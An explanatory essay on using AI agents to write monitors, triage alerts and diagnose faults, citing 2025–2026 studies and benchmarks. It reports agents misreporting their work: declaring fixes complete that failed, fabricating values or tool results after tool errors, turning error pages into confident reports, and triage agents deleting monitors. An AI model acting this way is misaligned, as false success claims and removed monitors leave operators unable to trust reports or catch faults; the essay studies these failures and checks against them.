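Ramp has gone further than most companies in letting agents write the whole rule. Ramp Labs' *How we made Ramp Sheets self-maintaining* describes how the team behind the company's spreadsheet product went from ten hand-written monitors to more than a thousand in a few weeks, or one for every 75 lines of code. The product has 10,000 users, according to the title of another version of the article, *Our 10,000-user app has one AI monitor for every 75 lines*.

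The team's first design had no monitors. An agent tested the product every night and found several real bugs a day, but it kept reading the same files and running the same tests, so it missed faults that occurred only in unusual situations. In the second design, an agent reads every code change when the team merges it and writes monitors for the new code. When a monitor fires, another agent tries to reproduce the problem in a copy of the software, proposes a repair and notifies the team. An engineer reviews each repair before it is applied, but Ramp Labs doesn't mention any review of the monitors.

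The second design found 40 real bugs in its first week and detected each one within minutes of a user running into it. In one case, the software failed when a user uploaded a spreadsheet with an unusual kind of embedded image, and the team had an alert and a proposed fix moments later. The ten older monitors covered only broad failures, such as a crash of the whole page, so they would probably have missed most of these bugs.

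The generated monitors also had bad thresholds. Ordinary use of the product triggered many alerts, most of them false, and the same issue triggered alerts repeatedly. The team added a triage step in which an agent first judges whether the alert is real. If the agent decides it is noise, it adjusts or deletes the monitor, which risks removing a good one. To prevent duplicates, an agent that proposes a repair adds a link to the monitor's description, and later agents that see the link do nothing. A different fault that triggered the same monitor in the meantime would presumably get no response either.

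This process corrects only monitors that fire too easily, because a monitor whose threshold is too high never triggers the triage agent. Ramp Labs reports the bugs its monitors caught, but not how many they missed or how many of the thousand monitors have ever fired. Conventional monitors are also imperfect. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) found that people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents in the services it covered, and that 11% of the incidents monitors reported were false alarms.

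Ramp Labs prints one generated monitor as an example. Its message warns that an agent in the spreadsheet product is active but that events are not reaching users' screens. The query beside it is:

```
avg(last_5m):sum:ramp.sheets.agent_active{*} by {service} < 1
```

This query tests whether the number of active agents has averaged less than one over five minutes, and it doesn't check events at all. If it were the whole rule, it would fire when nobody was using the product and fail to fire when agents were active but events were not arriving, which is the situation the message describes. Ramp Labs calls the rule a composite monitor that combines two signals, so the article may show only part of it, perhaps a part that the full rule negates. Either way, someone who read only the message would have no reason to suspect a problem.

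Ramp Labs advises teams to keep the monitoring they wrote by hand, because generated monitors are opaque and "not yet reliable enough to be your only line of defense". This advice fits the break-even calculation. Most of the thousand generated monitors cover details that were not monitored before, so even poor ones are of some use. They would become a danger if the team dropped its ten old monitors because of them.

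### Changes to existing rules

Some teams let models change existing alert rules but not write new ones. Yu, Mai and colleagues (2026) chose this approach in *AlertGuardian*, for a large internet company, because a model's randomness could introduce errors into new rules. Their agents look for rules that cause a lot of noise and propose changes. A proposal reaches an engineer only if its syntax is valid and a replay of past alerts shows that the revised rule would have kept every critical alert and removed nearly all the noise.

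Engineers accepted 375 of 1,174 proposals (32%). They accepted 81% of proposals to remove duplicate rules, but only a quarter of new thresholds and about a tenth of new time conditions, such as waiting until a problem has lasted five minutes. Yu and colleagues explain that time conditions are error-prone when a system's load varies. An engineer can reject a good rule or approve a bad one, so acceptance is not the same as correctness. But all 799 rejected proposals had passed the replay, so either the engineers were very cautious or the replay missed many bad changes.

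A replay contains only alerts that fired in the past, so it cannot show what the new rule would do during a kind of fault that has not happened yet. All the changes are also meant to reduce noise, and no step looks for faults that the old rules missed.

### Checks inferred from existing behaviour

An agent that learns what is normal from the running system assumes that the system is working. Suppose nobody had noticed the missing currency code, and the agent wrote its payments monitor a week later. It would find that 12% of payments fail on a typical day and might set the alert threshold at 20%, so the monitor would treat the failures caused by the missing code as normal.

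Setting a threshold statistically does not protect against faults in the past data. Yu and colleagues mention, as an example of a model's reasoning, a threshold based on the 95th percentile of the past 30 days, the level that readings exceeded only 5% of the time. Five per cent of 30 days is 36 hours, so if a fault raised the readings for two of those days, the threshold would be at the level of the fault, and a recurrence might not cross it.

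Tests are a better source of checks, because they record what a developer expected the software to do. A test is a small program that runs part of the software and compares the result with the right answer. *FlyCatcher* (Souza, Lou and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that turns tests into checkers, which run alongside the live software and raise an error when it misbehaves. One of its examples is a test from ZooKeeper, a program that coordinates groups of servers and keeps lists of items. The test adds an item to a list, removes it and confirms that the list is empty. It would still pass if a bug made ZooKeeper always return an empty list.

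FlyCatcher first has a model mark the operations in the test that change state, here adding and removing an item. The model then writes a checker that keeps its own copy of the list, updates it at each of those operations, and compares it with the real list each time. The checker therefore detects the bug as soon as anyone adds an item. FlyCatcher then runs the checker on further tests of the same software, and if any of them fails, it sends the error message to the model to try again.

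The model writes the checker without access to the code of the operations being checked, so it cannot copy a bug directly from that code. But FlyCatcher then tests the checker on trial runs of the existing software. If a bug shows up in those runs, a correct checker will report it, and FlyCatcher will treat the report as the checker's mistake and have the model rewrite the checker.

Souza and colleagues tested FlyCatcher on 400 tests from four large programs. With the model Claude Sonnet 4, it produced 334 checkers that passed its own trial runs, compared with 48 when the model got no error messages as feedback. Of the 334, 300 also passed the programs' complete test suites. These figures show that the checkers run and raise no alarms on software assumed to be healthy. They don't show that the checkers detect faults, because a checker that never raised an alarm would also pass.

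To test whether the checkers detect faults, the researchers planted small errors in ZooKeeper. The tests that FlyCatcher had started from ran the altered code but missed 1,822 of the errors. The checkers caught 26 of those, or 1.4%. Of 30 missed errors that the researchers examined, 18 made no difference to how the program worked, and in the other 12 the tests never triggered the faulty behaviour. If that sample is typical, the checkers caught about 3.5% of the errors that mattered and had no chance to detect most of the rest. An older tool without a language model caught five of the 26, but the researchers did not try it on the other errors.

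False alarms were rare per check. In five-minute runs of ZooKeeper with each of 80 checkers, 169 of 5.5 million checks failed. However, only 44% of the checkers checked anything, so the rest could not raise false alarms. The active checkers ran for about three hours in total and averaged roughly one false alarm a minute, though a few bad checkers may have raised most of them.

### Translating plain language into formal monitors

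Runtime verification seems to avoid these problems, provided that the property to be checked is stated correctly. An engineer states the property in temporal logic, a precise notation for the order and timing of events, and a program turns the formula into a monitor that provably checks it. Few engineers can write such formulas, but language models can translate them from plain English. *Watchdogs and Oracles* (Ferrando, 2025) discusses this combination and warns against trusting a model's formulas without checking them, because a subtle flaw can undermine the method's guarantee. The proof covers only the step from formula to monitor, so a person must still judge whether the formula means what the engineer intended. Ferrando does not measure how often models get it right.

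A formula can match the request and still be useless. Suppose the engineer asks for a monitor to check that "every accepted payment leads to an order", and the agent translates this as "whenever the shop accepts a payment, it eventually records an order". The monitor built from this formula can never raise an alarm, because a missing order could always be recorded later. The formula needs a time limit, such as 60 seconds. The engineer did not mention one, so the agent has to ask her or make one up.

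## Errors when agents sort alerts and diagnose faults

Some companies now have an agent read each alert and decide whether an engineer needs to see it. The agent can misjudge whether the alert is real, or recognise a real alert but identify the wrong cause. Either mistake can leave a fault unfixed while people believe someone has dealt with it.

### One alert, step by step

At 14:05 on the day of the faulty release, the shop's monitor raises its alert because the payment failure rate has been 12% for five minutes. This time the alert goes to a triage agent that can read the logs, metrics and traces. The agent can then close the alert as noise, escalate it to the on-call engineer, or silence the monitor temporarily.

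The agent starts by choosing what to check. It searches the checkout service's logs for lines marked "error" and finds none, because the service records a rejected payment as an ordinary event. It also checks whether the checkout page loads, and the page does. Both checks run correctly, but neither can detect this fault.

Next the agent forms hypotheses. The payment provider may be down, or the new release may have a bug. A criminal may also be testing a list of stolen card numbers, which would make rejections jump even if nothing at the shop were broken.

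The agent then rules out the provider because the status page is green, and the release because its search found no errors. That leaves stolen cards, and the agent finds some support for this explanation, since most of the rejected payments come from abroad. It closes the alert as card fraud, and the shop keeps losing 22 payments a minute. If the agent had grouped the rejections by reason, it would have seen that nearly all of them lacked a currency code.

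In *Cloud-OpsBench*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) recorded 754 faults in two demonstration systems, an online shop and a train-ticket service, and had eleven models investigate them. When a failed component had stopped writing logs, agents sometimes concluded that there was no evidence, although the missing logs were themselves a symptom. An agent could also test a connection on the wrong port and base its diagnosis on the resulting failure.

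In *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026) catalogued such failures. They gave six models the alerts from 300 faults in two demonstration systems, along with a map of the dependencies between components. They read 30 of the resulting investigations, drafted a list of what had gone wrong, and revised it over seven rounds, each with 20 new investigations. The final list has 16 failures, arranged here by the stage at which they cause harm.

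| Stage | Reasoning failures |
|---|---|
| Gathering evidence | Citing alerts or logs that do not exist; treating an imagined tool result as real; picking evidence arbitrarily; repeating steps without progress |
| Reading evidence | Misunderstanding what a metric measures; getting the arithmetic wrong |
| Forming a hypothesis | Blaming the component that shows the symptom; claiming a causal link that nothing supports; placing an effect before its cause; blaming one copy of a service without evidence that singles it out; fixing on the first explanation |
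| Ruling hypotheses out | Keeping a belief that later evidence contradicts; committing a logical fallacy; contradicting an earlier statement; speculating in circles |
| Concluding | Resting the diagnosis on weak or unspecific evidence |

The models were small enough for a company to run on its own hardware, and they did poorly. The best of them, Qwen 3 with 32 billion parameters, ranked the right component and type of fault first in 31% of cases on the easier system and 3.5% on the harder one. Current frontier models would do better, but the effect of tools is a more lasting result. In one test on the easier system, Llama 3.3 used tools to explore the system map step by step instead of receiving everything at once. The share of faults for which its top three answers included a path the fault could really have taken through the system rose from 61% to between 73% and 78%. The share with a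 correct diagnosis in the top three barely changed, from 29% to at most 31%. The tools made its explanations more plausible but hardly more accurate, which could mislead an engineer who judges a diagnosis by whether it makes sense.

### Why the two triage errors are unequal

A triage agent can pass on a false alarm or close a real alert. The difference lies in what happens afterwards.

Suppose the shop's monitors raise 1,000 alerts in a year, of which 100 are real and 900 are false alarms. If the agent closes 90% of the false alarms and 5% of the real alerts, it closes 810 false alarms and five real alerts. The on-call engineer receives the remaining 90 false alarms and 95 real alerts.

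The reviewer looks at all 185 alerts that reach her. Every false alarm wastes a few minutes, so she complains and someone adjusts the agent's instructions. The five real alerts are among the 815 that were closed and labeled "noise", and nobody has a reason to open them. To have a 95% chance of finding even one of the five, she would have to reread 367 closed alerts chosen at random. An agent that consults old incidents will also find a precedent for diagnosing the next failure of foreign payments as fraud.

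Some of the five will be discovered anyway, because customers complain or a second monitor fires. An engineer who then looks back will find the alert and the agent's note beside it. She is less likely to look back if the fault causes damage slowly or clears up by itself before anyone notices.

A team that adjusts its agent after each complaint will also tend to make it close more alerts, because engineers complain about false alarms they receive and cannot complain about real alerts they never saw. For example, with 900 false alarms and 100 real alerts, a new instruction might raise the share of false alarms the agent closes from 90% to 95% and the share of real alerts it closes from 5% to 15%. The engineer now receives 45 false alarms and 85 real alerts. The agent seems to her to have improved, since 65% of what it sends her is real, up from 51%, but it now closes 15 real alerts instead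 of 5.

Engineers also dismiss real alerts, as the Splunk survey showed, so a fair test would compare the agent's rate of wrongly closed alerts with theirs. STCLab's engineers see every raw alert, which avoids most of the problem of wrongly closed alerts, but they still have to sort through the noise.

### Agents that may delete monitors

Closing an alert loses one warning, but deleting the monitor, as Ramp's triage agents may do, loses every later one as well.

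If an agent has a 2% chance of wrongly deleting a useful monitor at each review, and the reviews are independent, the monitor survives n reviews with probability 0.98ⁿ. On average, 82% of useful monitors would remain after ten reviews each, and 36% after fifty.

Ramp's agents review only monitors that fire, so the losses are among monitors that have shown they can fire. A monitor that fires once a week is reviewed fifty times within a year.

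The 2% is an illustration, and the assumption that reviews are independent is doubtful. An agent that understands what a monitor is for will probably keep it every time, but one that misunderstands it may delete it at the first or second review. Suppose 90% of useful monitors are at no risk, and the agent has a 20% chance of deleting each of the others at every review. The average risk at the first review is still 2%. After fifty reviews, 90% of the monitors remain instead of 36%, but practically all the vulnerable ones are gone. These would be the monitors whose purpose is hard to see from the code, perhaps because an engineer added them after an unusual incident.

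An agent's mistakes do less damage if it silences monitors temporarily instead of deleting them. If the agent reviews a monitor every week and has a 2% chance each time of wrongly silencing it until the next review, the monitor is off for an average of 2% of the year. If the agent has the same 2% chance of wrongly deleting the monitor, and nobody restores it, the monitor is missing for an average of 38% of the first fifty weeks, and the share keeps growing.

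### How a wrong diagnosis ends the search

An engineer investigating a fault looks only until she has an explanation, so she misses anything she would have found by looking further.

In *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, a talk at the QCon conference in London, Alex Palcuie describes a mistake of this kind that he has seen repeatedly. He works on the Anthropic team that keeps the company's model Claude running, and he uses Claude to investigate its own outages. To produce each new piece of text, a language model needs intermediate results for all the text before it. The servers save these results in the KV cache so that they compute them only once. If the cache is lost, the servers have to process long prompts again from the beginning, which takes computing power that nobody had set aside. On Palcuie's graphs, the number of requests roughly doubles when the errors begin, and then requests and errors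 fall together.

When a lost cache creates extra load, Claude attributes the increase on the graph to rising demand and recommends more servers. Palcuie has corrected it six or seven times. He says a note in Claude's standing instructions fixes this case, but Claude still confuses correlation with cause in others. He also expects that a new colleague would immediately believe the problem was a lack of capacity.

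Acting on that explanation might appear to confirm it, because extra servers could absorb the load and stop the errors. The team could then close the incident without asking why the cache had failed, and the next failure would again look like a rise in demand on the graph.

A wrong diagnosis wastes time even when somebody notices it. For example, an engineer working alone might need 30 minutes to find a cause. A correct diagnosis from an agent might cut this to five minutes, while a wrong one might send her in the wrong direction for 40 minutes before she starts again, for a total of 70. If the agent is right with probability a, the average time is 5a + 70(1 − a), which is below 30 minutes only if a is above about 62%. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, the model GLM-5.1 found the right component and type of fault in 78% of cases in the online shop and 53% in the ticket service. With these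 invented times, it would save almost 11 minutes per incident in the shop and waste between five and six in the ticket service.

An agent can stop searching after a partial diagnosis, just as it can after a wrong one. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) gave agents up to an hour to repair broken applications, and planted more than one fault in 12 of its 20 tasks. In 595 attempts at those tasks, the agent made some of the necessary changes but not all of them. It declared the work complete in 549 of the 595, but only 15 passed. These results suggest that an agent's statement that it has fixed a system is very weak evidence of a repair when there may be a second fault.

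Agents also stopped before the service had recovered. In 340 attempts across the benchmark, the agent made every change in the reference solution and broke nothing else, but failed for this reason. Sometimes a restart was still in progress. More often, damage that the fault had already done, such as a backlog of jobs or duplicated records, kept the service outside its normal range. Fu and colleagues found that more reasoning barely helped. For the eight models that had the same five settings for how long to reason, the success rate rose from 39% at the lowest setting to 44% at the highest, a difference that chance could explain.

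An agent can give a correct diagnosis without gathering the evidence to confirm it. For each cause, Wang and colleagues worked out which sets of observations would be enough to confirm it, then checked whether the agent had completed any one set. GPT-5 gave the right answer in 68% of the online shop's cases, but nearly half of those right answers were unconfirmed. In one investigation, an agent correctly reported that a setting pointed to the wrong servers without looking at how the servers were labelled. The researchers read 100 investigations by three models in which the answer was correct but unconfirmed. In 73, the agent had stopped at a log line or event that showed the symptom, and in 22 it had guessed from evidence that fitted more than one cause. In the other five, the agent had reached the answer by a valid route that the researchers had overlooked.

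An engineer who receives such a report gets the right answer in that instance, but she cannot verify it from the evidence in the report, which lacks the observation that would distinguish a right answer from a wrong one.

### What agents do well

Palcuie's account describes two successes in as much detail as the failure. On New Year's Eve, Claude Opus 4.5 began returning internal server errors, and Palcuie asked Claude to investigate. Within seconds, Claude traced the errors to image-processing code that had been live for weeks without causing trouble. It opened several of the failing requests and found that each contained exactly 22 images. It then searched for similar requests and identified about 200 accounts, all of which had started sending 22 images that evening.

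Claude could have stopped after finding a bug to fix, but it also checked when the accounts had been created. It found about 4,000 accounts from the same period with the same pattern of email address, registered at nine a minute, and 3,800 of them had never sent a request. It correctly told Palcuie that this was fraud and that he should stop looking at the errors. He says that he would have filed a bug for another team and would not have called the account-abuse team on a holiday.

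In the other case, a program kept crashing in production. A colleague who had joined two or three months earlier and had no on-call training asked Claude to look at the logs. Claude found the file, the line number and the failed check before Palcuie had finished reading two pages of logs by hand.

Both successes depended on reading a lot of data quickly, which Palcuie thinks models do better than any person. He now often asks Claude before he opens a dashboard, but he still says it can't take over on-call work because it has trouble identifying causes. The New Year's Eve investigation is a partial exception, since fraud was a conclusion about the cause. But each step there led to a fact that Claude could look up, whereas interpreting the cache graph requires knowing which line's change caused the other's. Claude also had help from files that Palcuie and his company had written, which explained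 how a request travels through the system and where to find the important data.

Better software around the model can also improve diagnoses. Wang and colleagues ran GLM-5.1 both in a simple loop and inside Codex, OpenAI's program for coding agents. In the online shop, Codex raised the share of correct diagnoses from 81% to 86% and the share of investigations with complete evidence from 68% to 83%. In the ticket service, these shares rose from 55% to 67% and from 38% to 81%. Codex used more than twice as much text per case as the simple loop in the shop and about 60% more in the ticket service, which seems worthwhile for a diagnosis that an engineer can check. Giving three models examples of earlier successful investigations raised their average share of correct diagnoses from 70% to 79% in the shop but lowered it from 58% to 56% in the ticket service.

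### Benchmark scores

A company considering buying a triage agent will probably look at benchmark scores. Several new benchmarks appeared in 2026, and their tasks differ widely.

*SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to reproducing an engineer's shift. An agent looks after a running application for 90 minutes and checks the alerts every two minutes. About 60 faults occur during the first hour, with around six active at any time. The agent earns a third of the credit for a fault by reporting an incident that includes one of the fault's alerts, a third by naming the responsible service and the faulty piece of code or configuration, and a third by repairing the fault before the researchers remove it, which they do after four to twelve minutes.

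The best score, 41.3 out of 100, went to an agent that groups alerts with fixed rules and calls its model, Kimi K2.5, only once per round. A script without a language model scored 33.5 and beat every other agent. Repairs almost never succeeded, and with Kimi K2.5, five of the nine agents left more of the traffic failing or slow than when nobody intervened. Tian and colleagues chose a rate of 60 faults an hour, which no real team faces, to put the agents under stress. One agent did better with five or ten faults per run, though those runs also differed in other ways.

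*Cloud-OpsBench* gives the agent one fault at a time, along with a description of the symptom. GLM-5.1 had the best result in the online shop (78%) and GPT-5 in the ticket service (68%). In the ticket service, GPT-5 solved 88% of the faults that Wang and colleagues had classed as easy and 89% of the medium ones, but none of the hard ones, which were slowdowns during which every component could appear healthy. A high average score therefore gives little assurance to a team whose worst incidents are slowdowns of this kind.

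*CloudIR-Bench* (Tran, Ha and colleagues, 2026) gives models a short written summary of a real incident at one of five cloud services, such as GitHub or Microsoft Azure, but no telemetry, and asks them to name the cause. A program scores how closely each answer resembles the cause that the company published. On the measure meant to capture similarity in meaning, all eight models averaged between 77 and 82 out of 100. Yet when the researchers read 375 answers from three of the models, they judged only 26.4% correct. One answer scored well because it repeated the symptom in the right words, but it blamed a failed file upload on "the backend service, API, or database". The actual cause was a configuration change in a load balancer, which distributes traffic among servers.

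An engineer could seldom name the cause from such a summary either, so the 26.4% is little guide to how models perform when they have logs. It is more worrying that the models declined to name a cause for lack of evidence in only 16 of the 276 wrong answers, though the task did ask them to name one. A triage agent with the same habit would give confident explanations even when it lacked the information to support them.

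IBM Research and the testing company Artificial Analysis published the benchmark ITBench-AA in 2026. It tests whether agents can name the fault in each of 59 sets of recorded evidence. Frontier models score below 50%, according to the title of the benchmark's announcement. Fu and colleagues include ITBench-AA in their comparison of benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Task | Best result | Scores detection? | Cases with no fault? |
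|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRE-Marathon, Tian and colleagues | Report, locate and repair about 60 overlapping faults | 41.3 out of 100 (rule-based grouping with Kimi K2.5) | Yes | No |
| Incident-Arena, Fu and colleagues | Repair a broken application, 20 tasks | 64.3% (GPT-6 Astra) | No | No |
| Cloud-OpsBench, Wang and colleagues | Name the component and the type of fault, 754 cases | 78% in the shop (GLM-5.1), 68% in the ticket service (GPT-5) | No | No |
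| CloudIR-Bench, Tran and colleagues | Name the cause from a written summary, 950 reports | 27% of hand-checked answers (GPT-4.1) | No | No |
| ITBench-AA | Name the fault from recorded evidence, 59 tasks | Below 50% | No | No |

In four of the five rows, the agent knows something is broken and has no reason to dismiss the alert, so the scores don't measure how often an agent would close a real alert as noise. SRE-Marathon gives some indication, because its agents have to work out from the alerts whether anything is wrong. The best agent failed to report a matching incident for 22.5% of the faults, though some of those faults may never have triggered an alert.

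SRE-Marathon does not penalize agents for reporting faults that do not exist. One agent, ORBIT, called the reporting tool as many as 152 times per round as the faults piled up. Engineers on a real team would soon stop reading its reports, but ORBIT received credit for detecting 77% of the faults, even though it correctly located less than 1% of them.

A benchmark needs cases without a fault to catch agents that report faults where none exist. Fu and colleagues compare 13 benchmarks, and only ORCA-bench (2026) fully meets this condition. Its agents search recorded telemetry for faults, and 195 of its 1,079 tasks contain none. The weakest model tested invented an implausible cause in 40% of its reports.

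## Failures that agents report as normal results

An agent can fail at its task and still record it as done. This happened in the shop's nightly comparison of orders and payments when the payment provider's file arrived empty. It can also happen when a tool returns an error message and the agent treats it as data.

### How an error becomes a clean record

Suppose the agent calls a tool to download the day's payments while the provider's server is overloaded. The server returns a web page that reads "503 Service Unavailable". The tool checks only that something arrived, so it saves the page as the payments file and reports a successful download.

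The error page then enters the agent's context, the text from which the model works out its next step. As with the empty file, the agent finds no conflicts and fills in its usual record:

```
{"date": "2026-10-06", "finished_at": "02:14", "status": "finished",
 "orders_checked": 181204, "mismatches": 0,
 "summary": "All orders match the provider's payments."}
```

The agent did read 181,204 orders, but it made up the summary. A language model would be likely to write that summary after a count of zero mismatches. The table shows the results the usual checks would give for this record.

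| Check | What it tests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival | A record exists by 06:00 | Pass |
| Format | The record has every field, and each holds the right type of value | Pass |
| Status | The status is "finished" | Pass |
| Threshold | There are no more than ten mismatches | Pass |
| Comparison with other nights | The number of orders is close to normal | Pass |
| Comparison with the source | The provider's file has about as many payments as there are orders | Fail (0 payments) |

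The first five checks look only at the record, which the agent wrote. The last one opens the file.

### Twenty-two silent failures in one system

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes failures like this in a personal assistant that Wu runs on a single Mac. The assistant has about 40 scheduled jobs, some of which use language models to summarise articles and notes and send the results to the user's chat app. Wu protects it with 4,286 automated tests and 827 other checks. Between 9 April and 2 June 2026, Wu recorded 22 incidents in which something had failed while every automated indicator stayed green.

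In the most striking case, a model turned an error page into a false news analysis. Each night, a job passes about 290 notes to a model, which picks out interesting signals, and a model then combines the signals into a digest. One night, a malformed character in a note cut a request short, and the system rejected the request with an "HTTP Error 400" message. The script wrote error messages to the same output stream as its results, so the next step received the errors in place of the signals. The model looked for a theme in them and wrote a confident analysis of a "crisis" at the AI model hosting company Hugging Face, which it called a "Hugging Face platform crisis". The system delivered this as an ordinary digest. Wu's most important repair was a short addition to the script to send error messages to a separate stream.

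Wu puts three other incidents in the same class. In one, the system had stored an automatic alert in the chat history, and 36 minutes later the model answered an unrelated question with invented instructions for changing the Mac's security settings. In another, a list of research papers led a model to announce a software release that had never happened. In the third, the model call for a weekly review failed, and an ordinary script filled the review with leftover headings and recorded that the model had written it.

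Wu reports that the failures stayed silent for between 13 hours and 60 days, although the paper also describes a nine-hour outage in which three alarms failed. In the 13-hour case, the agent saved notes in a file that happened to control the assistant. Its contents made the model answer every message with a code that the software removes before sending, so the user received nothing. In the 60-day case, backups to an external disk were failing because macOS had denied the backup job access. macOS had also denied the diagnostic tools access, so they returned empty output, which the diagnosis recorded as normal.

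People reading the output caught roughly 70% of the failures, for example because a digest looked shallow or had not arrived. Tests caught almost none, partly because Wu included only silent failures, and a fault that a test catches never becomes silent. Wu also reviewed the first 15 incidents and found that the checks in place beforehand could not have fully caught any of them. The checks added afterwards would at least partly block a repeat of 13.

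The study covers one system with one operator over eight weeks. Wu and Claude, which had helped build the system, classified the incidents, and no outsider repeated the classification. Claude also co-wrote the incident reports and drafted the manuscript under Wu's supervision. Wu has published the incident reports, so others can check them. The study omits failures that nobody had noticed by June, so the longest unnoticed failure may have lasted more than 60 days. The 70% share is approximate, and Wu acknowledges that it may reflect an unusually attentive operator.

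We therefore can't infer much about other companies from these percentages. The incidents do show that agents in real use turn error messages into plausible reports. They are also a warning for monitoring, because a person reads the output of Wu's assistant, but if the shop's nightly record goes only to an automated monitor, nobody will notice that it looks odd.

### Explicit failure values

In the shop's case, the trouble began when the download tool reported success. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) measured how much such a report matters. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash look up a value, such as an account balance or server load, with a tool that never returned anything usable. They counted an answer as dishonest if the model stated a value that the tool's response could not support, or declined to answer for an invented reason, such as a company policy.

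Across 688 questions, 14.1% of the answers were dishonest. None of the 172 answers given after the tool returned the status "error" were dishonest, but 45.3% were when the tool returned the status "ok" with "[REDACTED]" instead of the value.

The obvious remedy is to make tools report their failures. The shop's download tool could check that the file begins with the expected column names and return an error if it doesn't. Sethi and colleagues proposed this kind of change but did not test it.

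When the researchers instructed the model to begin its answer with a line giving the retrieval status as OK or FAILED, dishonest answers fell from 14.1% to 0.87%. An instruction to verify the tool's result, without a word for failure, reduced them only to 6.5%. The status line also helped, though less, when the researchers added it to the standard prompts of three popular agent frameworks, cutting dishonest answers by about half in one and by nearly four-fifths in another. They examined the prompts of nine frameworks, and none included instructions for what to do when a tool fails.

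Every tool call in the main test failed, so a model that always wrote FAILED would have scored perfectly. The results therefore don't show how often the status line would raise a false alarm after a successful call. Another model from the same family graded the answers, and one person checked a sample of 30.

An output contract is a fixed set of rules for what an agent's record must contain. A team can use it to set a failure value, which the agent writes when it could not do the job. The shop's contract might allow the statuses "finished", "incomplete" and "failed". The monitor should then raise an alert when the status is missing or is anything except "finished". In tests by Sethi and colleagues, models that left out the status line made up an answer nearly half the time.

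### Checks against source data

A failure value helps only if the agent notices the failure. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) tested four agents on 30 tasks with real files and databases and caused faults on purpose. In 17.3% of 2,100 runs, the agent stated a wrong or unsupported answer as fact. When the operating system refused access to a file, agents usually admitted that they could not get the data, and the rate was 15.3%. When a tool returned only part of the data without an error, the rate rose to 38.3%. In one such run, an agent added up half the rows of a sales table and reported a total of $32,000 instead of $48,750.

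Instructing the agents never to invent values lowered the overall rate to 13.7%, but the rate for partial data remained at about 40%. The agents invented values unintentionally in these cases because they treated the partial data as complete.

Kaynar and colleagues then added a checker that compares the numbers in an answer with what the tools returned and recalculates simple totals, while a stronger model gives the agent advice after an error. Wrong answers stated as fact fell from 17.3% to 10.8% of runs, and correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3%. For partial data, the rate of wrong answers stated as fact fell only to 32.1%, and a version without the stronger model's final check did not reduce it. Recalculating a total from incomplete rows gives the same total, so this check does not reveal that rows are missing.

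To catch partial data, a check has to compare the data with a figure obtained separately. For example, the shop could ask the provider for the number and total value of the day's payments and compare both with the file. Kaynar and colleagues did not test such a check. It would miss the missing payments if the provider calculated its totals from the same incomplete file.

### Results from tools that never ran

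Agents sometimes report a result from a tool that has not run. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) tested 13 models with simulated calendar, weather, medical and shopping tools. Depending on the model, 0% to 42.5% of runs ended with such a made-up result.

The main cause is the harness, the software that reads the model's output and runs its tool calls. Models often wrote a tool call and a final answer in the same output. Gurram's harness accepted the final answer and ended the run before making the call. This happened in 462 of the 469 runs in which a commercial model received nothing from a tool. When Gurram switched one model to an interface with a built-in format for requesting tools, the share of its runs with a tool call rose from 61% to 93.5%. A harness could also reject any final answer that follows an unexecuted call. Gurram expects such changes to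 prevent much of the fabrication, but does not report how much.

Checking the wording of an answer can miss these failures. Gemini 2.0 Flash got 63.4% of tasks right by a crude text match, because its answers mentioned the right city or event. When Gurram compared the answers with the correct tool results, it got 5.6% right.

Gurram also tried a trace monitor, which applies rules to the log of a run. It withholds the answer if there were two tool errors or if the answer contains a number that no tool returned. With GPT-4o-mini, the share of tasks with a wrong answer fell from 55.8% to 32.8%. But the monitor withheld a third of all answers, and withholding a third at random would have lowered the share to 37.1%. The monitor did no better than withholding answers at random with three open-weight models, and it rarely withheld an answer with Gemini 2.0 Flash.

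Even the small advantage with GPT-4o-mini disappeared when Gurram graded the answers against the correct tool results. The monitor had withheld answers to 186 of those tasks. The model got 100 of them wrong without the monitor, but 186 tasks chosen at random would have included about 130 wrong answers. In an earlier version of the paper, Gurram claimed that the monitor reduced made-up answers in every model that called tools, but later withdrew that claim. A team that tests such a monitor should also compare it with random withholding, because any monitor that withholds enough answers will reduce the number of wrong ones.

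A separate tool log can more directly expose calls that never happened. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes a system in which the software that runs the tools writes a receipt for every call. The receipt contains the tool's name, the time, the number of results and a digital fingerprint of the output. The software signs it with a key that the model never sees, so the model cannot forge one. A second program compares the agent's statements with the receipts. This check detected 94.2% of references to calls that had not taken place and 91.3% of false statements that a search had found nothing. Basu had inserted these errors into correct answers, so the system may do worse on errors that agents make themselves.

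Receipts would not have helped the shop on the night of the error page, because a receipt proves what a tool returned but not that the result was correct. The receipt would have accurately recorded that the download took place.

The log can also show a successful call with the wrong input. Gurram replaced one detail in an agent's first tool call with a valid but wrong one, such as another city, and the share of wrong answers rose from 52.4% to 74.5%. If the shop's agent compared the previous day's two files again by mistake, every call would succeed and the files would match. To catch this mistake, a check would have to compare the date in each call with the date in the task. Gurram suggests checks of this kind but does not report a fair test of one.

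### Claims of success

*CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents are right when they say they have completed a task. Two agents received the same 361 tasks on a desktop computer, such as brightening a picture in a presentation and saving it under a given name. The stronger agent used the model qwen3.7-plus, and the weaker one was a small open model, UI-TARS-1.5-7B.

| | Stronger agent | Weaker agent |
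|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 290 (80.3%) | 113 (31.3%) |
| Claims of completion | 331 | 214 |
| Claims that were right | 267 (80.7%) | 96 (44.9%) |
| Failures the agent declared | 0 | 142 |

The stronger agent's claims of success were right 80.7% of the time, but it solved 80.3% of all tasks, so the claims added almost no information. The weaker agent's claims were right only 44.9% of the time, but they were more informative because it solved only 31.3% of all tasks.

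The stronger agent's claims were also least reliable after long runs. They were right 88% of the time when it finished within ten steps, but only 41% after more than fifty. Of its 71 failures, 64 ended with a claim of success, and 61 of those claims mentioned no obstacle. Yet the agent had written remarks such as "going in circles" during most of the failed runs, and during 45% of the successful ones. In one run it noted that it should declare the task infeasible, then reported the task as done. The verification stage in the agent's software accepted every claim without checking anything.

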